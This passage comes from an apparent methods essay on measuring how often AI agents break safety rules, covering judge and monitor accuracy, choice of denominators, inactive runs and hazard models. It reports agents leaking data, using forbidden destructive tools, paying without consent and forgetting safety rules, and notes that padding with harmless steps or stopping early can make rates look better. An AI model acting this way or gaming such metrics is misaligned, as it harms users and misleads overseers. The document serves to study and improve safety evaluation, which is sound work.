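On *OS-Harm*, a benchmark of computer-use agents, the judge both caught the violation and found the right step in about half of the unsafe episodes. It flagged only 39 of the 61 unsafe episodes. In the benchmark's published figures, which Setia and colleagues reproduced, the judge and a human annotator chose the same step in 77% of the episodes that both had flagged.

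A flag on the wrong step does not change a per-episode rate, but it matters when the evaluator wants to know which rule the agent broke or whether two flags refer to the same violation.

The timing of a flag also matters for a monitor meant to stop the agent. *StepShield* measures this with the *early intervention rate*, the share of detected rogue episodes in which the first flag comes at the first rogue step or within the next three. The guard with 847 rules scored 0.23, no better than the 0.24 expected from flagging a random step. On average, its first flag came five steps before the agent did anything wrong. A judge based on GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.89.

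Only the first flag counts, so a correct flag at step 8 gets no credit if it follows a false alarm at step 3. An ordinary episode-level score would count that false alarm as a successful detection. Most of the rule-based guard's 86% sensitivity came from such false alarms.

A judge with good timing can still give an inaccurate harm rate. In *StepShield*'s larger test set, 8.1% of episodes are rogue. Felicia and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, 60% of the model judge's alerts would be correct, compared with 9% of the rule-based guard's. Without a correction, the estimated harm rate would be about 13% using the model judge and 78% using the rule-based guard.

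### The AgentHarm-Traj audit

A judge's score can also change when the evaluator changes how much each step counts. Demirkiran and Ernstberger showed this with AgentHarm-Traj, a dataset of 731 steps from 197 interactions for testing guards that check tool calls before they run. The 72 harmful interactions average 7.29 steps each and the 125 benign ones average 1.65, so 37% of the interactions are harmful but 72% of the steps are unsafe.

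They scored a guard called TS-Guard first by weighting every step equally, and then by weighting every interaction equally, so each step in a long interaction counted for less. The table also includes recall, precision and specificity, which can be calculated from the published scores. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of recall and specificity.

| Equal weight for each | Unsafe share of the weight | Recall | Precision | Specificity | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
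|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 72% | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.902 | 0.754 |
| Interaction | 37% | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.719 | 0.776 |

The guard's decisions are the same in both rows, but F1 falls because precision depends on the mix of safe and unsafe cases. When interactions count equally, safe steps carry 63% of the weight instead of 28%, so false alarms count for more relative to correct flags, which lowers precision while recall barely changes.

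Balanced accuracy gives the safe and unsafe classes equal weight, so the change in their shares does not directly affect it. It rises slightly because specificity rises. The guard raised false alarms somewhat more often in the longer benign interactions, which count for less under the new weighting.

TS-Guard's lower F1 does not mean that it is less useful. A guard that flagged every step would have an F1 of 0.836 when steps count equally, 0.066 below TS-Guard. It would score about 0.535 when interactions count equally, and TS-Guard's lead would grow to 0.184. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.5 in both cases. Demirkiran and Ernstberger recommend reporting scores for the unit named in the claim, so a claim about tasks needs more than a score over steps.

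The dataset also cannot test whether a guard finds the step at which an agent's behaviour becomes unsafe, because every step from a harmful interaction is labelled unsafe and every step from a benign one is labelled safe. Repeated segment identifiers appear in 57 of the 72 harmful interactions and in none of the benign ones, so some of the difference in length may come from how the dataset was built.

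### Disagreement between judges

Two capable judges can produce very different harm rates from the same logs. *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents in 250 scenarios each, where an ordinary request could lead to harm across several connected services. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol judged every episode. The OR rule counts an episode as harmful if either judge does, and the AND rule requires both.

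| Agent | Claude Opus 5 as judge | GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.4% | 19.6% | 7.6% | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 28.8% | 22.4% | 18.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.0% | 23.6% | 19.6% | 50.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.8% | 39.6% | 31.6% | 60.8% |

Jung and colleagues used the AND rule for their main results. For Claude Opus 4.8, the judges agreed on only about a quarter of the episodes that at least one considered harmful. The four agents rank in the same order in every column, but the gaps between them vary widely. GLM-5.2's rate is about four times Claude Opus 4.8's under the AND rule and about twice as high under the OR rule.

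The OR rule misses fewer violations than the AND rule but raises more false alarms. Without known labels, the table cannot show which column is closest to the truth. Each judge gave the agent from its own company a lower rate than the other judge did, which could be a sign of favouritism. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also the more lenient judge for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, so this evidence is weak.

A judge can also change its verdict when the evaluator rewords the safety policy. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, rewrote policies without changing their meaning. This reversed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the variation from repeating the same prompt, though the larger GPT-5.6 Sol showed no such excess. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one reversed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. Judges should respond this way, but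 two harm rates are therefore comparable only if the judges applied equally strict policies.

### Unresolved labels

Sometimes a judge gives no usable verdict, because the evidence is unclear or because software cannot parse its answer. Weng and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash on 300 trajectories but could use only 245 of its results because of parsing failures. The evaluator must decide how to handle the missing cases.

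Jung and colleagues count a missing verdict as not harmful, which can only lower the rate. In *StepSafe*, annotators mark every action in an ambiguous episode as allowed to continue, which would lower a per-step rate based on those labels. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* excludes an unresolved trajectory from the denominator unless the judge has already identified a violation in it. This gives a higher rate than counting the excluded trajectories as safe.

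Suppose the judge cannot resolve 20 of agent B's 60 clean episodes, perhaps because they are long. Dropping them raises B's per-episode rate from 40% to 50%, although its behaviour is unchanged. An evaluator can show how much the unresolved episodes matter by calculating the rate twice, first counting them all as safe and then all as unsafe. For B, this gives a range of 40% to 60%. Setia and colleagues report *coverage*, the share of episodes with a verdict, next to each recall figure. Their state judge gave no verdict on 26 of 75 browser episodes.

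Dropping cases can change the direction of a result. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* reports that adding skills, which are reusable instructions, raised Nemotron-30B's unsafe action rate from 65.5% to 66.7% on a set of 65 harmful requests. These percentages match 36 unsafe trajectories out of 55 without skills and 34 out of 51 with them, which suggests that 10 and 14 trajectories, respectively, were dropped. Adding skills lowered the rate from 55.4% to 52.3% if all the dropped trajectories were safe, but raised it from 70.8% to 73.8% if they were all unsafe.

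## Choosing the denominator

The table gives the four basic rates for agents A and B. It also gives violations per completed task, which is the total number of violations divided by the number of tasks the agent finished.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step rate | 20/1,000 = 2% | 50/5,000 = 1% | B |
| Per-episode rate | 20/100 = 20% | 40/100 = 40% | A |
| Violations per episode | 20/100 = 0.20 | 50/100 = 0.50 | A |
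| Per-opportunity rate | 20/100 = 20% | 50/250 = 20% | Equal |
| Violations per completed task | 20/25 = 0.80 | 50/80 = 0.625 | B |

Both agents broke a rule at one in five opportunities, so neither was more careful when a rule applied. Their other rates differ because they had different numbers of opportunities per step, per episode and per completed task. One in 10 of A's steps was an opportunity, compared with one in 20 of B's, so B's per-step rate is half of A's. But B had 2.5 opportunities per episode and A had one, so B's per-episode rate is higher. A had four opportunities per completed task and B had about three, so A's rate per completed task is higher.

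### Who needs which rate

A developer can use the per-step rate to estimate how much of a log someone must read to find a violation. On average, A commits one violation every 50 steps and B commits one every 100. To find out whether a model follows a rule when the rule applies, the developer needs the per-opportunity rate.

A user who delegates a single task needs the per-episode rate, which is the chance that something will go wrong. An operator who has to clean up after the agent needs the average number of violations per episode. Over 1,000 similar tasks, the operator should expect about 200 violations from A and 500 from B.

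An operator buying completed work, like the company in the example, should start with violations per completed task. B completed 80 tasks with 50 violations. At its current rates, A would need 320 attempts to complete as many and would commit 64 violations. This assumes the company has 320 similar tasks. If A instead retried the 75 tasks it failed, it would probably complete a smaller share, because those tasks are likely to be harder.

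The answer changes if employees finish whatever the agent leaves undone. If they commit $e$ violations per task, the total for all 100 tasks is $20 + 75e$ with A and $50 + 20e$ with B, so A leads to fewer violations when $e$ is below about 0.55. A is the safer choice with careful employees, but they would have 75 tasks to finish instead of 20. If nobody else can do the work, B commits fewer violations per completed task.

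### Steps and episodes

The number of steps depends partly on the software around the model. Suppose an agent deletes ten files, including two that a rule protects. If its tool deletes one file at a time, the agent takes ten steps and has a per-step rate of 20%. If the agent can run scripts, it may put all ten delete commands in one script. It then deletes the same files in one step, and the two violations give a rate of 200%.

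For robots, developers choose the length of a step. Halving the length of the control steps in *SafeVLA-Bench* would double the number of steps in the same movement and halve the number of collisions per step.

Extra harmless steps also lower the per-step rate. If B reread files until its episodes lasted 100 steps instead of 50, its rate would fall from 1% to 0.5% with the same 50 violations. Per-step rates are most useful for comparing versions of an agent that run in the same software, attempt the same tasks and take a similar mix of steps.

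Per-episode rates avoid these problems because the evaluator decides what counts as a task. But they treat a five-step episode and a 149-step episode alike, and they depend on how the evaluator divides up the work. Suppose the evaluator splits each of B's 50-step tasks into five 10-step tasks, and B takes the same actions. There are now 500 episodes, and 40 to 50 of them contain a violation, depending on how many of the pairs of violations fall in the same short episode. B's per-episode rate drops from 40% to between 8% and 10%, below A's 20%.

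Transport researchers have the same difficulty. In October 2000, Roger Ford used British government figures in the magazine *Modern Railways* to compare the risks of different kinds of travel. Air travel caused 0.05 deaths per billion passenger kilometres and car travel 3.1, which makes flying about 60 times safer. But air travel caused 117 deaths per billion passenger journeys and car travel 40, which makes flying about three times as dangerous. Flights are much longer than car journeys, and accidents cluster around take-off and landing, so the extra kilometres add little risk. Extra steps spent reading files lower an agent's per-step rate in the same way. Someone deciding whether to drive or fly to a particular city should compare the risks over that distance, not the risks of an average journey.

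### Opportunities

Of these measures, the per-opportunity rate best reflects how reliably an agent follows a rule, but the evaluator has to define what counts as an opportunity. This is easy for some rules. In *SAFEMANIP*, for instance, software can count the events that trigger a rule, such as a robot grasping an object.

For other rules, deciding which steps count as opportunities for a violation takes more judgement. Suppose an agent sends 40 emails, 10 of them after it has read a customer's bank details, and leaks the details in two. If every email counts as an opportunity, the rate is 5%. If only the 10 later emails count, it is 20%. The narrower definition is better here because the agent could not have leaked details it had not yet seen.

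Even when opportunities are well defined, the agent's behavior affects how many are counted in the denominator. An agent that reads the file with the bank details and then sends many unnecessary but harmless emails lowers its rate. An agent that completes the task without opening the file avoids the risk, but the per-opportunity rate doesn't reflect this. An agent that gives up early may face only the easy opportunities, which makes it look more reliable than an agent that continues to the hard ones.

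Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMCPBench*, show how much it matters to exclude runs in which the agent could not have broken the rule. They tested 24 models on 750 tasks that required tools such as databases and web services. Each model attempted every task three times, giving 54,000 runs. In 8,496 of them, the agent had access to a destructive tool it was not supposed to use. Agents used such a tool in 75 of these runs (0.9%). Dividing by all 54,000 runs would give 0.14%, but 84% of those runs had no forbidden tool to misuse.

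The 0.9% is a rate per eligible episode, not per opportunity, so a run counts in the denominator even if the agent stopped before it had any reason to consider the destructive tool. Kamiński and colleagues report that even the weakest models seldom used one, but this may be partly because those models did so little. Across all tasks, the lowest-scoring model, SmolLM3-3B, averaged 1.6 calls per attempt, compared with 4.2 for the highest-scoring model, Qwen3.7-Max. The tasks may also have given the models little reason to use a destructive tool. One category consists of requests that only require reading data, on servers that also have destructive tools.

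### Completed tasks

Dividing violations by completed tasks appeals to people who pay for results, but the rate is easy to miscalculate. An evaluator might count only the violations in completed tasks, which leaves out harm from failed runs. For example, an agent that leaks a customer's bank details has harmed the customer even if it also fails its task of updating their address.

A rate per completed task has to count violations from failed tasks too, because dropping them can reverse which agent looks safer. With all violations counted, A has 20 in 25 completed tasks, or 0.80 per task, and B has 50 in 80, or 0.625. Suppose 15 of A's violations and 10 of B's occurred in tasks that the agents failed. If the evaluator drops these, A has 5 violations, or 0.20 per completed task, and B has 40, or 0.50, so A looks safer.

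Even when calculated correctly, the rate of violations per completed task is unstable if the agent completes few tasks and undefined if it completes none. It also combines the number of violations with the number of completed tasks, which a developer may want to track separately. An agent can halve the rate by committing half as many violations or by completing twice as many tasks.

*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that counts a task only if the agent completes it without a violation. The benchmark has 375 tasks in three business web applications, with a total of 3,057 policies attached. The six categories of policy include asking for the user's consent, staying within permitted areas and not inventing data.

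Let $C_i$ equal 1 if the agent completes task $i$ and 0 otherwise, let $V_i$ be the number of violations in that task, and let $N$ be the number of tasks. *Completion under Policy*, or CuP, is:

$$\text{CuP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i \, \mathbf{1}\{V_i = 0\}$$

Levy and colleagues tested three agents, all based on GPT-4o. The table's last column shows the share of completed tasks without violations, calculated by dividing CuP by the completion rate.

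| Agent | Completed | Completed with no violation (CuP) | Violation-free share of completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | 33.8% | 20.0% | 59% |
| WorkArena Legacy | 26.0% | 15.0% | 58% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% | 80% |

WebVoyager ranks last when the denominator is all tasks and first when the denominator is completed tasks. According to Levy and colleagues, the gap between its completion rate and its CuP is small because it seldom reached states where the policies applied, not because it acts more safely.

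The completion rate and CuP credit an agent with a task if any of three attempts succeeds, so both are higher than the rate a user should expect from a single attempt. AWM succeeded without a violation on all three attempts for only 5% of tasks, so its average rate for a single attempt should lie between 5% and 20%.

An agent that does nothing completes no tasks, so it cannot get a good CuP. But CuP measures useful work and is not a harm rate. A failed task scores zero whether the agent broke no policies or ten, so an evaluator also needs to count violations.

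CuP also depends on how many policies the evaluator attaches to each task. It fell from 18.2% for tasks with one policy to 7.1% for those with more than five, while the completion rate barely changed. CuP would fall even if agents followed each policy equally well, because every extra policy is another way to lose credit for the task. The drop alone therefore doesn't show that agents struggle with several constraints at once, though Levy and colleagues take it as evidence of this and may be right.

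The counts given earlier for A and B are enough to calculate a CuP range for each. A completed 25 tasks and had violations in 20 episodes, so it completed between 5 and 25 tasks without a violation. B completed 80 tasks and had violations in 40 episodes, so it completed at least 40 tasks without a violation, and at most 60, because only 60 of its episodes had none. B's CuP is therefore between 40% and 60%, which is higher than A's 5% to 25% regardless of which episodes had the violations.

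To see which kinds of policy the agents broke, Levy and colleagues calculate a *Risk Ratio* for each category $d$:

$$\text{Risk Ratio}_d = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} V_{i,d}}{P_d}$$

Here $V_{i,d}$ is the number of violations of category $d$ in task $i$, and $P_d$ is the number of policies in that category across the benchmark. AWM broke the benchmark's 322 consent policies 37 times and WorkArena Legacy broke them 4 times, so the formula gives ratios of 0.115 and 0.012. The paper reports 0.44% for AWM, which does not match the formula, so readers should be careful when comparing its published ratios.

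The Risk Ratio is not a per-opportunity rate, because its denominator includes policies that the agent never had a chance to break. An agent that gets stuck on the first page of every task would have a low ratio in most categories. Rules about staying within permitted areas make up 1,120 of the 3,057 policies, yet the agents rarely triggered them. Levy and colleagues suggest that these rules apply late in long tasks, a stage the agents seldom reached. To turn the Risk Ratio into a per-opportunity rate, an evaluator would have to record which policies the agent had a chance to break in each run.

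### Agents that do nothing

Suppose a third agent refuses all 100 office tasks without taking a step. If no rule required it to act, it committed no violations, so its per-episode rate and its violations per episode are both zero, the best possible scores. The other three measures are undefined, because the agent has no steps, opportunities or completed tasks to divide by. An undefined rate is awkward in a table of results, but readers can tell from it that the agent did no work.

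Agents that are active but incompetent are harder to spot. Potham (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Adherence to Hierarchical Safety Principles*, tested six models in small grid worlds, where they had to reach a goal while following a rule. When the rule was never to pick up a blue key, Llama 4 Scout complied in 95% of episodes and Llama 4 Maverick in 30%. This gap reflects ability rather than obedience, because Scout generally failed when it tried to pick things up and Maverick could do it. When the rule was never to step on red tiles, Scout complied less often than Maverick, in 30% of episodes compared with 75%.

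Potham also ran each scenario without the rule. If an agent rarely takes an action even when allowed to, a low violation rate is little evidence that it follows a rule against that action.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, separate safe choices from failures to act. They collected 700 moments from real phone use at which the next action matters for safety. In one, the user has asked for a song and the screen demands payment for a subscription before the download. The agent sees the request, the recent history and the screen, and proposes one action. Asking the user before paying is safe and paying is unsafe, while tapping somewhere irrelevant counts as no useful action. With $N$ moments:

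$$\frac{N_{\text{safe}}}{N} + \frac{N_{\text{unsafe}}}{N} + \frac{N_{\text{no useful action}}}{N} = 1$$

The main results cover 684 of the moments. The table shows four of the eight agents. Its last column divides the number of unsafe actions by the total number of safe and unsafe actions, leaving out moments with no useful action.

| Agent | Safe | Unsafe | No useful action | Unsafe share of useful actions |
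|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 12.0% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 10.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 79.8% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 33.3% |

Across all moments, AutoGLM 9B took unsafe actions slightly less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro. But it did nothing useful in 71.5% of cases, and when it did act, it chose the unsafe action more than twice as often as Gemini.

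There is good evidence that agents fail to take useful actions mainly because they are unable to. Across the eight agents, the share of moments with a useful action correlated strongly with performance on ordinary phone tasks ($r = 0.91$), while the share of useful actions that were safe correlated only weakly ($r = 0.24$). Eight agents are too few to estimate either correlation precisely. When Tang and colleagues removed the screenshots in a separate test on 200 moments, the average share of moments with no useful action rose from 35.3% to 77.0%, and the unsafe share fell from 13.0% to 4.1%. An evaluator who looked only at the unsafe share would mistake this loss of ability for an improvement in safety.

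The "no useful action" category also contains some reasonable actions that the answer key did not include. In 98 of its 2,390 cases, the agent asked the user for help when the key expected a different safe action. Counting these as safe would raise an agent's safe share by at most 4.8 percentage points.

Every agent in this test faces the same moments, so an agent cannot improve its score by stopping before it reaches the difficult ones. But the test does not measure how often an agent would reach such moments on its own, so estimating the risk of delegating a whole task still requires complete episodes.

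Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, exclude inactive cases from the violation rate and report them separately. Their benchmark, EconSafeBench, has 828 cases in which an agent makes an economic decision, such as placing a trade or setting a wage. Each run of a case ends in a violation, a compliant action or no action. If $V$, $C$ and $I$ are the numbers of each, then:

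$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{V}{V+C} \qquad\qquad \text{no-action rate} = \frac{I}{V+C+I}$$

Violation rates across eight models ranged from 8.5% for GLM-5 to 40.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For some groups of cases, however, the result depends heavily on how the evaluator treats inactivity. In one group, the user asked the agent to set a wage below the legal minimum, and GLM-5 took no action in 71% of runs. Ling and colleagues calculated its violation rate in three ways:

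| Treatment of runs with no action | GLM-5's violation rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as compliant | 17% |
| Leave them out | 57% |
| Count them as violations | 88% |

These percentages fit 48 runs with 8 violations, 6 compliant actions and 34 runs with no action. The best way to count the 34 depends on why the agent did not act, and the no-action rate includes both refusals and failures to use the wage tool. Refusing to set an illegal wage is a good response, so leaving refusals out of the denominator makes the agent look worse than it is. If the agent could not work out how to use the tool, counting its inactivity as compliance makes it look better than it is.

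Leaving out inactive runs can also make an agent look safer than it is. A model that acts only in easy cases may have a low violation rate because it never attempted the hard ones. GLM-5 had the lowest violation rate overall, but it took no action in more than 20% of runs in 11 of the benchmark's 53 groups of cases.

An evaluator could resolve much of this by reading the inactive runs and labelling each one as a refusal or a failure. Refusals would count as compliant, and failures would stay out of the denominator. In the wage cases, GLM-5's violation rate would then be 17% if all 34 inactive runs were refusals, 26% if half were, and 57% if none were.

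## Relating step rates to episode rates

An evaluator may want an agent's per-episode rate but know only its per-step rate, for example because the developer published only the per-step rate. A simple formula converts one into the other, but it assumes that every step carries the same risk, which is rarely true in real episodes.

### The conversion formula

Suppose an agent has the same probability $p$ of committing a violation at every step, regardless of what happened earlier, and every episode lasts $T$ steps. As with a judge's false alarms, the probability of a clean episode is $(1-p)^T$, so:

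$$P(\text{at least one violation}) = 1-(1-p)^T$$

If the risk is 0.1% per step and an episode has 100 steps, the chance of at least one violation is 9.5%.

Multiplying $p$ by $T$ gives 10%, which is slightly too high here. But the product is an upper bound that holds even if the steps are not independent. Each episode with a violation adds at least one to the total count, so there cannot be more such episodes than violations. Dividing both by the number of episodes gives:

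$$\text{per-episode rate} \leq \text{per-step rate} \times \text{mean episode length}$$

The bound holds for any set of logs, even if the episodes differ in length. It is most useful when violations are rare. A per-step rate of 1% over 190 steps gives a bound of 190% on the episode rate, which can't exceed 100% anyway.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step rate | 2% | 1% |
| Steps per episode | 10 | 50 |
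| Per-episode rate from the formula | 18.3% | 39.5% |
| Upper bound | 20% | 50% |
| Actual per-episode rate | 20% | 40% |

The formula approximately gives the episode rate for both agents because their violations are spread across episodes roughly as they would be by chance. Agent A's episode rate equals its upper bound because none of its episodes has more than one violation.

### Unequal lengths, unequal tasks and clusters

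Suppose the risk is 1% at every step, but half of the episodes last 10 steps and the other half last 190. The mean length is 100 steps, and the formula gives a per-episode rate of 63% for that length. But 9.6% of the short episodes and 85.2% of the long ones contain a violation, so the actual rate is 47%.

The formula overestimates the rate because an episode counts only once, however many violations it contains. Lengthening an episode from 100 steps to 190 adds 22 percentage points to its risk, while shortening one from 100 to 10 removes 54. An evaluator who knows each episode's length can avoid this error by applying the formula to each episode and averaging the results.

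Differences in risk between tasks have a similar effect. If every episode lasts 50 steps, but the risk is 2% per step in half the tasks and zero in the rest, the average risk is 1% per step. The formula gives an episode rate of 39.5%, but the true rate is 31.8%. To correct this, the evaluator needs a separate per-step rate for each kind of task, because knowing the episode lengths is not enough.

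Violations can also cluster within episodes. If 100 episodes of 50 steps each contain 50 violations in total, the per-step rate is 1%. The per-episode rate is 50% if no episode has more than one violation, but only 5% if five episodes have ten violations each, perhaps because the agent kept retrying a forbidden action. The formula gives 39.5% in both cases, which is too low for the first and nearly eight times the actual rate for the second.

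The same problem arises when estimating the step rate from the episode rate. An evaluator who knows only that 5% of 50-step episodes contain a violation could solve the formula for $p$ and get about 0.1% per step, a tenth of the real rate. Clustering also makes an estimated rate less certain than it would be with the same number of independent steps, so evaluators use clustered standard errors.

### Hazards

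To allow for risk that changes, an evaluator can replace the constant $p$ with a *hazard*. The hazard at step $t$, written $h_t$, is the probability of a first violation at that step, given that none has occurred and the episode is still running. If every episode runs for $T$ steps, the chain rule of probability gives:

$$P(\text{at least one violation}) = 1-\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t)$$

The conversion formula is the special case in which every hazard equals $p$. The chain rule does not require independence, because each hazard is conditional on the earlier steps being clean.

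In the office log, the first four steps presented no opportunity for a violation, so their hazards are zero. Suppose the hazard is 5% when the agent edits the customer record and 20% when it emails the courier. The probability that the episode contains a violation is then $1-(0.95 \times 0.80)$, or 24%.

The average hazard counts only first violations and excludes all the steps that follow them, so it differs from the per-step rate. In the example with ten violations in each of five episodes, the per-step rate is 1% but the average hazard is only about 0.1%. Using that hazard in the conversion formula gives the correct per-episode rate of about 5%.

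### How risk changes during an episode

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) reviews evidence that one error makes another more likely. In repeated runs of a tool-use benchmark, after a call departed from the usual sequence, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to do so too, with the model and task held fixed. In another study, a coding agent based on GPT-4 eventually succeeded with 90.5% of its edits, but with only 57.2% after a failed edit. The second result is weaker evidence because difficult tasks produce more failed edits in the first place. Both results concern task errors, not safety violations.

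Wang and colleagues use a simple model to show why recovery matters. An agent starts in a clean state and has a 3% chance per step of making an error that puts it in a contaminated state. From there, it has a 5% chance per step of failing irreversibly. The hazard is zero at the first step, because a clean agent cannot fail, and then rises towards 3%. Over 100 steps, the agent has about a 90% chance of failing. If it also has a 25% chance per step of noticing and correcting an error, its chance of failing drops to about 40%. These probabilities are illustrative, not estimates from real agents.

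Wang and colleagues used Claude to trace where the fault began in 95 failed runs. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, the median fault entered 18% of the way through. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* found that the first unsafe behaviour occurred within the first two turns in 93 of 170 unsafe episodes. Both figures cover only failed or unsafe episodes, so they don't show whether the hazard is highest at the start. To calculate the hazard at the second turn, an evaluator needs to know how many episodes reached that turn without a violation, including those that stayed safe to the end.

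Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, did follow all their episodes, although they studied broken commitments instead of harm. In their version of the marshmallow test, an agent could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait until the end for a larger one. Across 84,540 episodes with eight models, 6.2% of agents took the small reward at the start. At a constant hazard of 6.2% per step, the conversion formula predicts that 72% would take it within 20 steps. About 17% did, so the average hazard after the start was below 1% per step.

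Some models were much more likely than others to give in early, so the agents still waiting were mostly the patient ones. Waiting need not have made any particular agent more patient. Differences between tasks can have the same effect. Suppose half of the tasks have a constant hazard of 10% per step and the other half 1%. The overall hazard falls from 5.5% at the first step to 2.3% at the 20th, because most of the episodes still without a violation are on the safer tasks.

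The same problem affects research on how often agents fail at long tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard of failure for each minute that a task would take a person. He later argued instead, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the hazard falls. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Zhao proves that success rates for tasks of different lengths cannot distinguish these two hypotheses, because a mixture of constant hazards can produce the same curve as a falling one.

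Repeated runs of each task can help show whether the hazard is constant within a task. If it is, the chance that two short runs both succeed should equal the chance that one run twice as long succeeds. If the hazard rises during the task, the two short runs will both succeed more often than the long run does.

Zhao applied this idea to public data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five most capable models in the older of two data releases, the results suggested a rising hazard. This conclusion depends on several assumptions that cannot be checked against the data, including that a long task behaves like a short one that continues for longer.

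### Risk levels and task types

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori studied how safety risk builds up during a task. They ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks, producing 357 trajectories averaging 8.3 steps. After each step, they assigned the agent one of five risk levels, based on the most sensitive data it had accessed, the most powerful type of tool it had used and whether its actions could be undone. The highest level, "violated", includes sending a message outside the system after reading sensitive data.

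They then fitted a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. The table's rows show the agent's current level, and its columns show the agent's level one step later.

| Current level | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Mild | 0% | 74% | 13% | 0% | 13% |
| Elevated | 0% | 0% | 81% | 12% | 7% |
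| Critical | 0% | 0% | 0% | 93% | 7% |

An agent that starts at the safe level cannot commit a violation at its first step. Its hazard at the second step is about 5%, because it has a 32% chance of having reached the mild level, where the hazard is 13%, and a 14% chance of having reached the elevated level, where the hazard is 7%. By the fifth step, the hazard is about 9%.

An agent at the mild level has a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps, higher than the 29.5% at the critical level, because the model pools different kinds of task. Mild states occurred mostly in communication tasks, where violations were common, while critical states occurred in all kinds of task.

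| Type of task | Episodes | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 (100%) |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| System administration | 90 | 4 (4%) |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 (3%) |

The overall rate of 52% does not match the rate for any of the four task types. In communication tasks, an agent at the mild level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance was below 5% at every level. A single conversion formula for all 40 tasks would therefore mislead a company that uses agents for only one kind of work.

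The 100% rate for communication tasks may be too high. The labels depend mainly on which tools and files the agent used, so an email could count as a violation even if the agent had removed the sensitive data before sending it. The Markov chain is also an approximation. A statistical test rejected the assumption that the next level depends only on the current one, and using the two previous levels raised prediction accuracy from 75.3% to 83.6%.

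### Counting opportunities

Because many steps carry no risk, an evaluator can track the hazard from one opportunity to the next instead of from step to step. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, prove a lower bound of this kind. Suppose the hazard at every opportunity is at least $\varepsilon$, whatever has happened up to that point. Then over $n$ opportunities:

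$$P(\text{at least one violation}) \geq 1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

The bound does not require independence. Each opportunity multiplies the probability of no violations so far by at most $1-\varepsilon$, so after $n$ opportunities that probability is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$.

Here $n$ counts opportunities, not turns of conversation. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, a conversation with 100 turns but only five opportunities has a lower bound of 4.9%. Using the number of turns would wrongly give 63%.

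Agents A and B both broke a rule at 20% of their opportunities, and converting this per-opportunity rate to a per-episode rate works well for both. A had one opportunity per episode, so the formula gives 20%. If half of B's episodes had two opportunities and half had three, the formula gives about 42%, close to the actual 40%.

These calculations use an average rate, but the lower bound requires the minimum rate across opportunities. An agent that breaks a rule at 20% of opportunities may have no chance of breaking it at many of them, which makes $\varepsilon$ zero and the bound useless.

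An agent can face some risk at every opportunity and still never commit a violation. If the hazard starts at 50% and halves at each opportunity after that, the agent has about a 29% chance of never committing one, even with unlimited opportunities. Shen and colleagues show that a violation is certain to occur eventually if the minimum hazards add up to infinity, as they do when the hazard never drops below some fixed positive value.

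They also built a benchmark to test whether agents forget safety rules. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to delete a file but to back it up first. After a long, harmless conversation on other subjects, the user asks the agent to resume the task. In one version the user repeats the backup rule, and in the other the agent has to remember it. The benchmark has 103 scenarios, and each model attempted every version five times.

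After a long conversation, GPT-5.5 completed the task unsafely in 12.4% of runs when the user did not repeat the rule and in 1.0% when the user did. After a short conversation, the rate was 1.0% without the rule being repeated. The agent faced the same decision each time, so the earlier conversation must have changed the hazard.

A *GHOST* event is a matched pair of runs in which the agent completes the task safely when the user repeats the rule but unsafely when the user does not. This happened in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's pairs (95% confidence interval 6.4% to 17.1%). Since each scenario has one sensitive action, the 12.4% is close to a per-opportunity rate for rules the agent has to remember. The conversations had between 56 and 160 messages, but neither figure is a risk per turn.

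An agent with memory can also carry risk from one episode to the next. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) had an email agent work through 1,867 messages from an Enron mailbox, from the period before the energy company collapsed. Violations increased over time, but they also increased for an agent without memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

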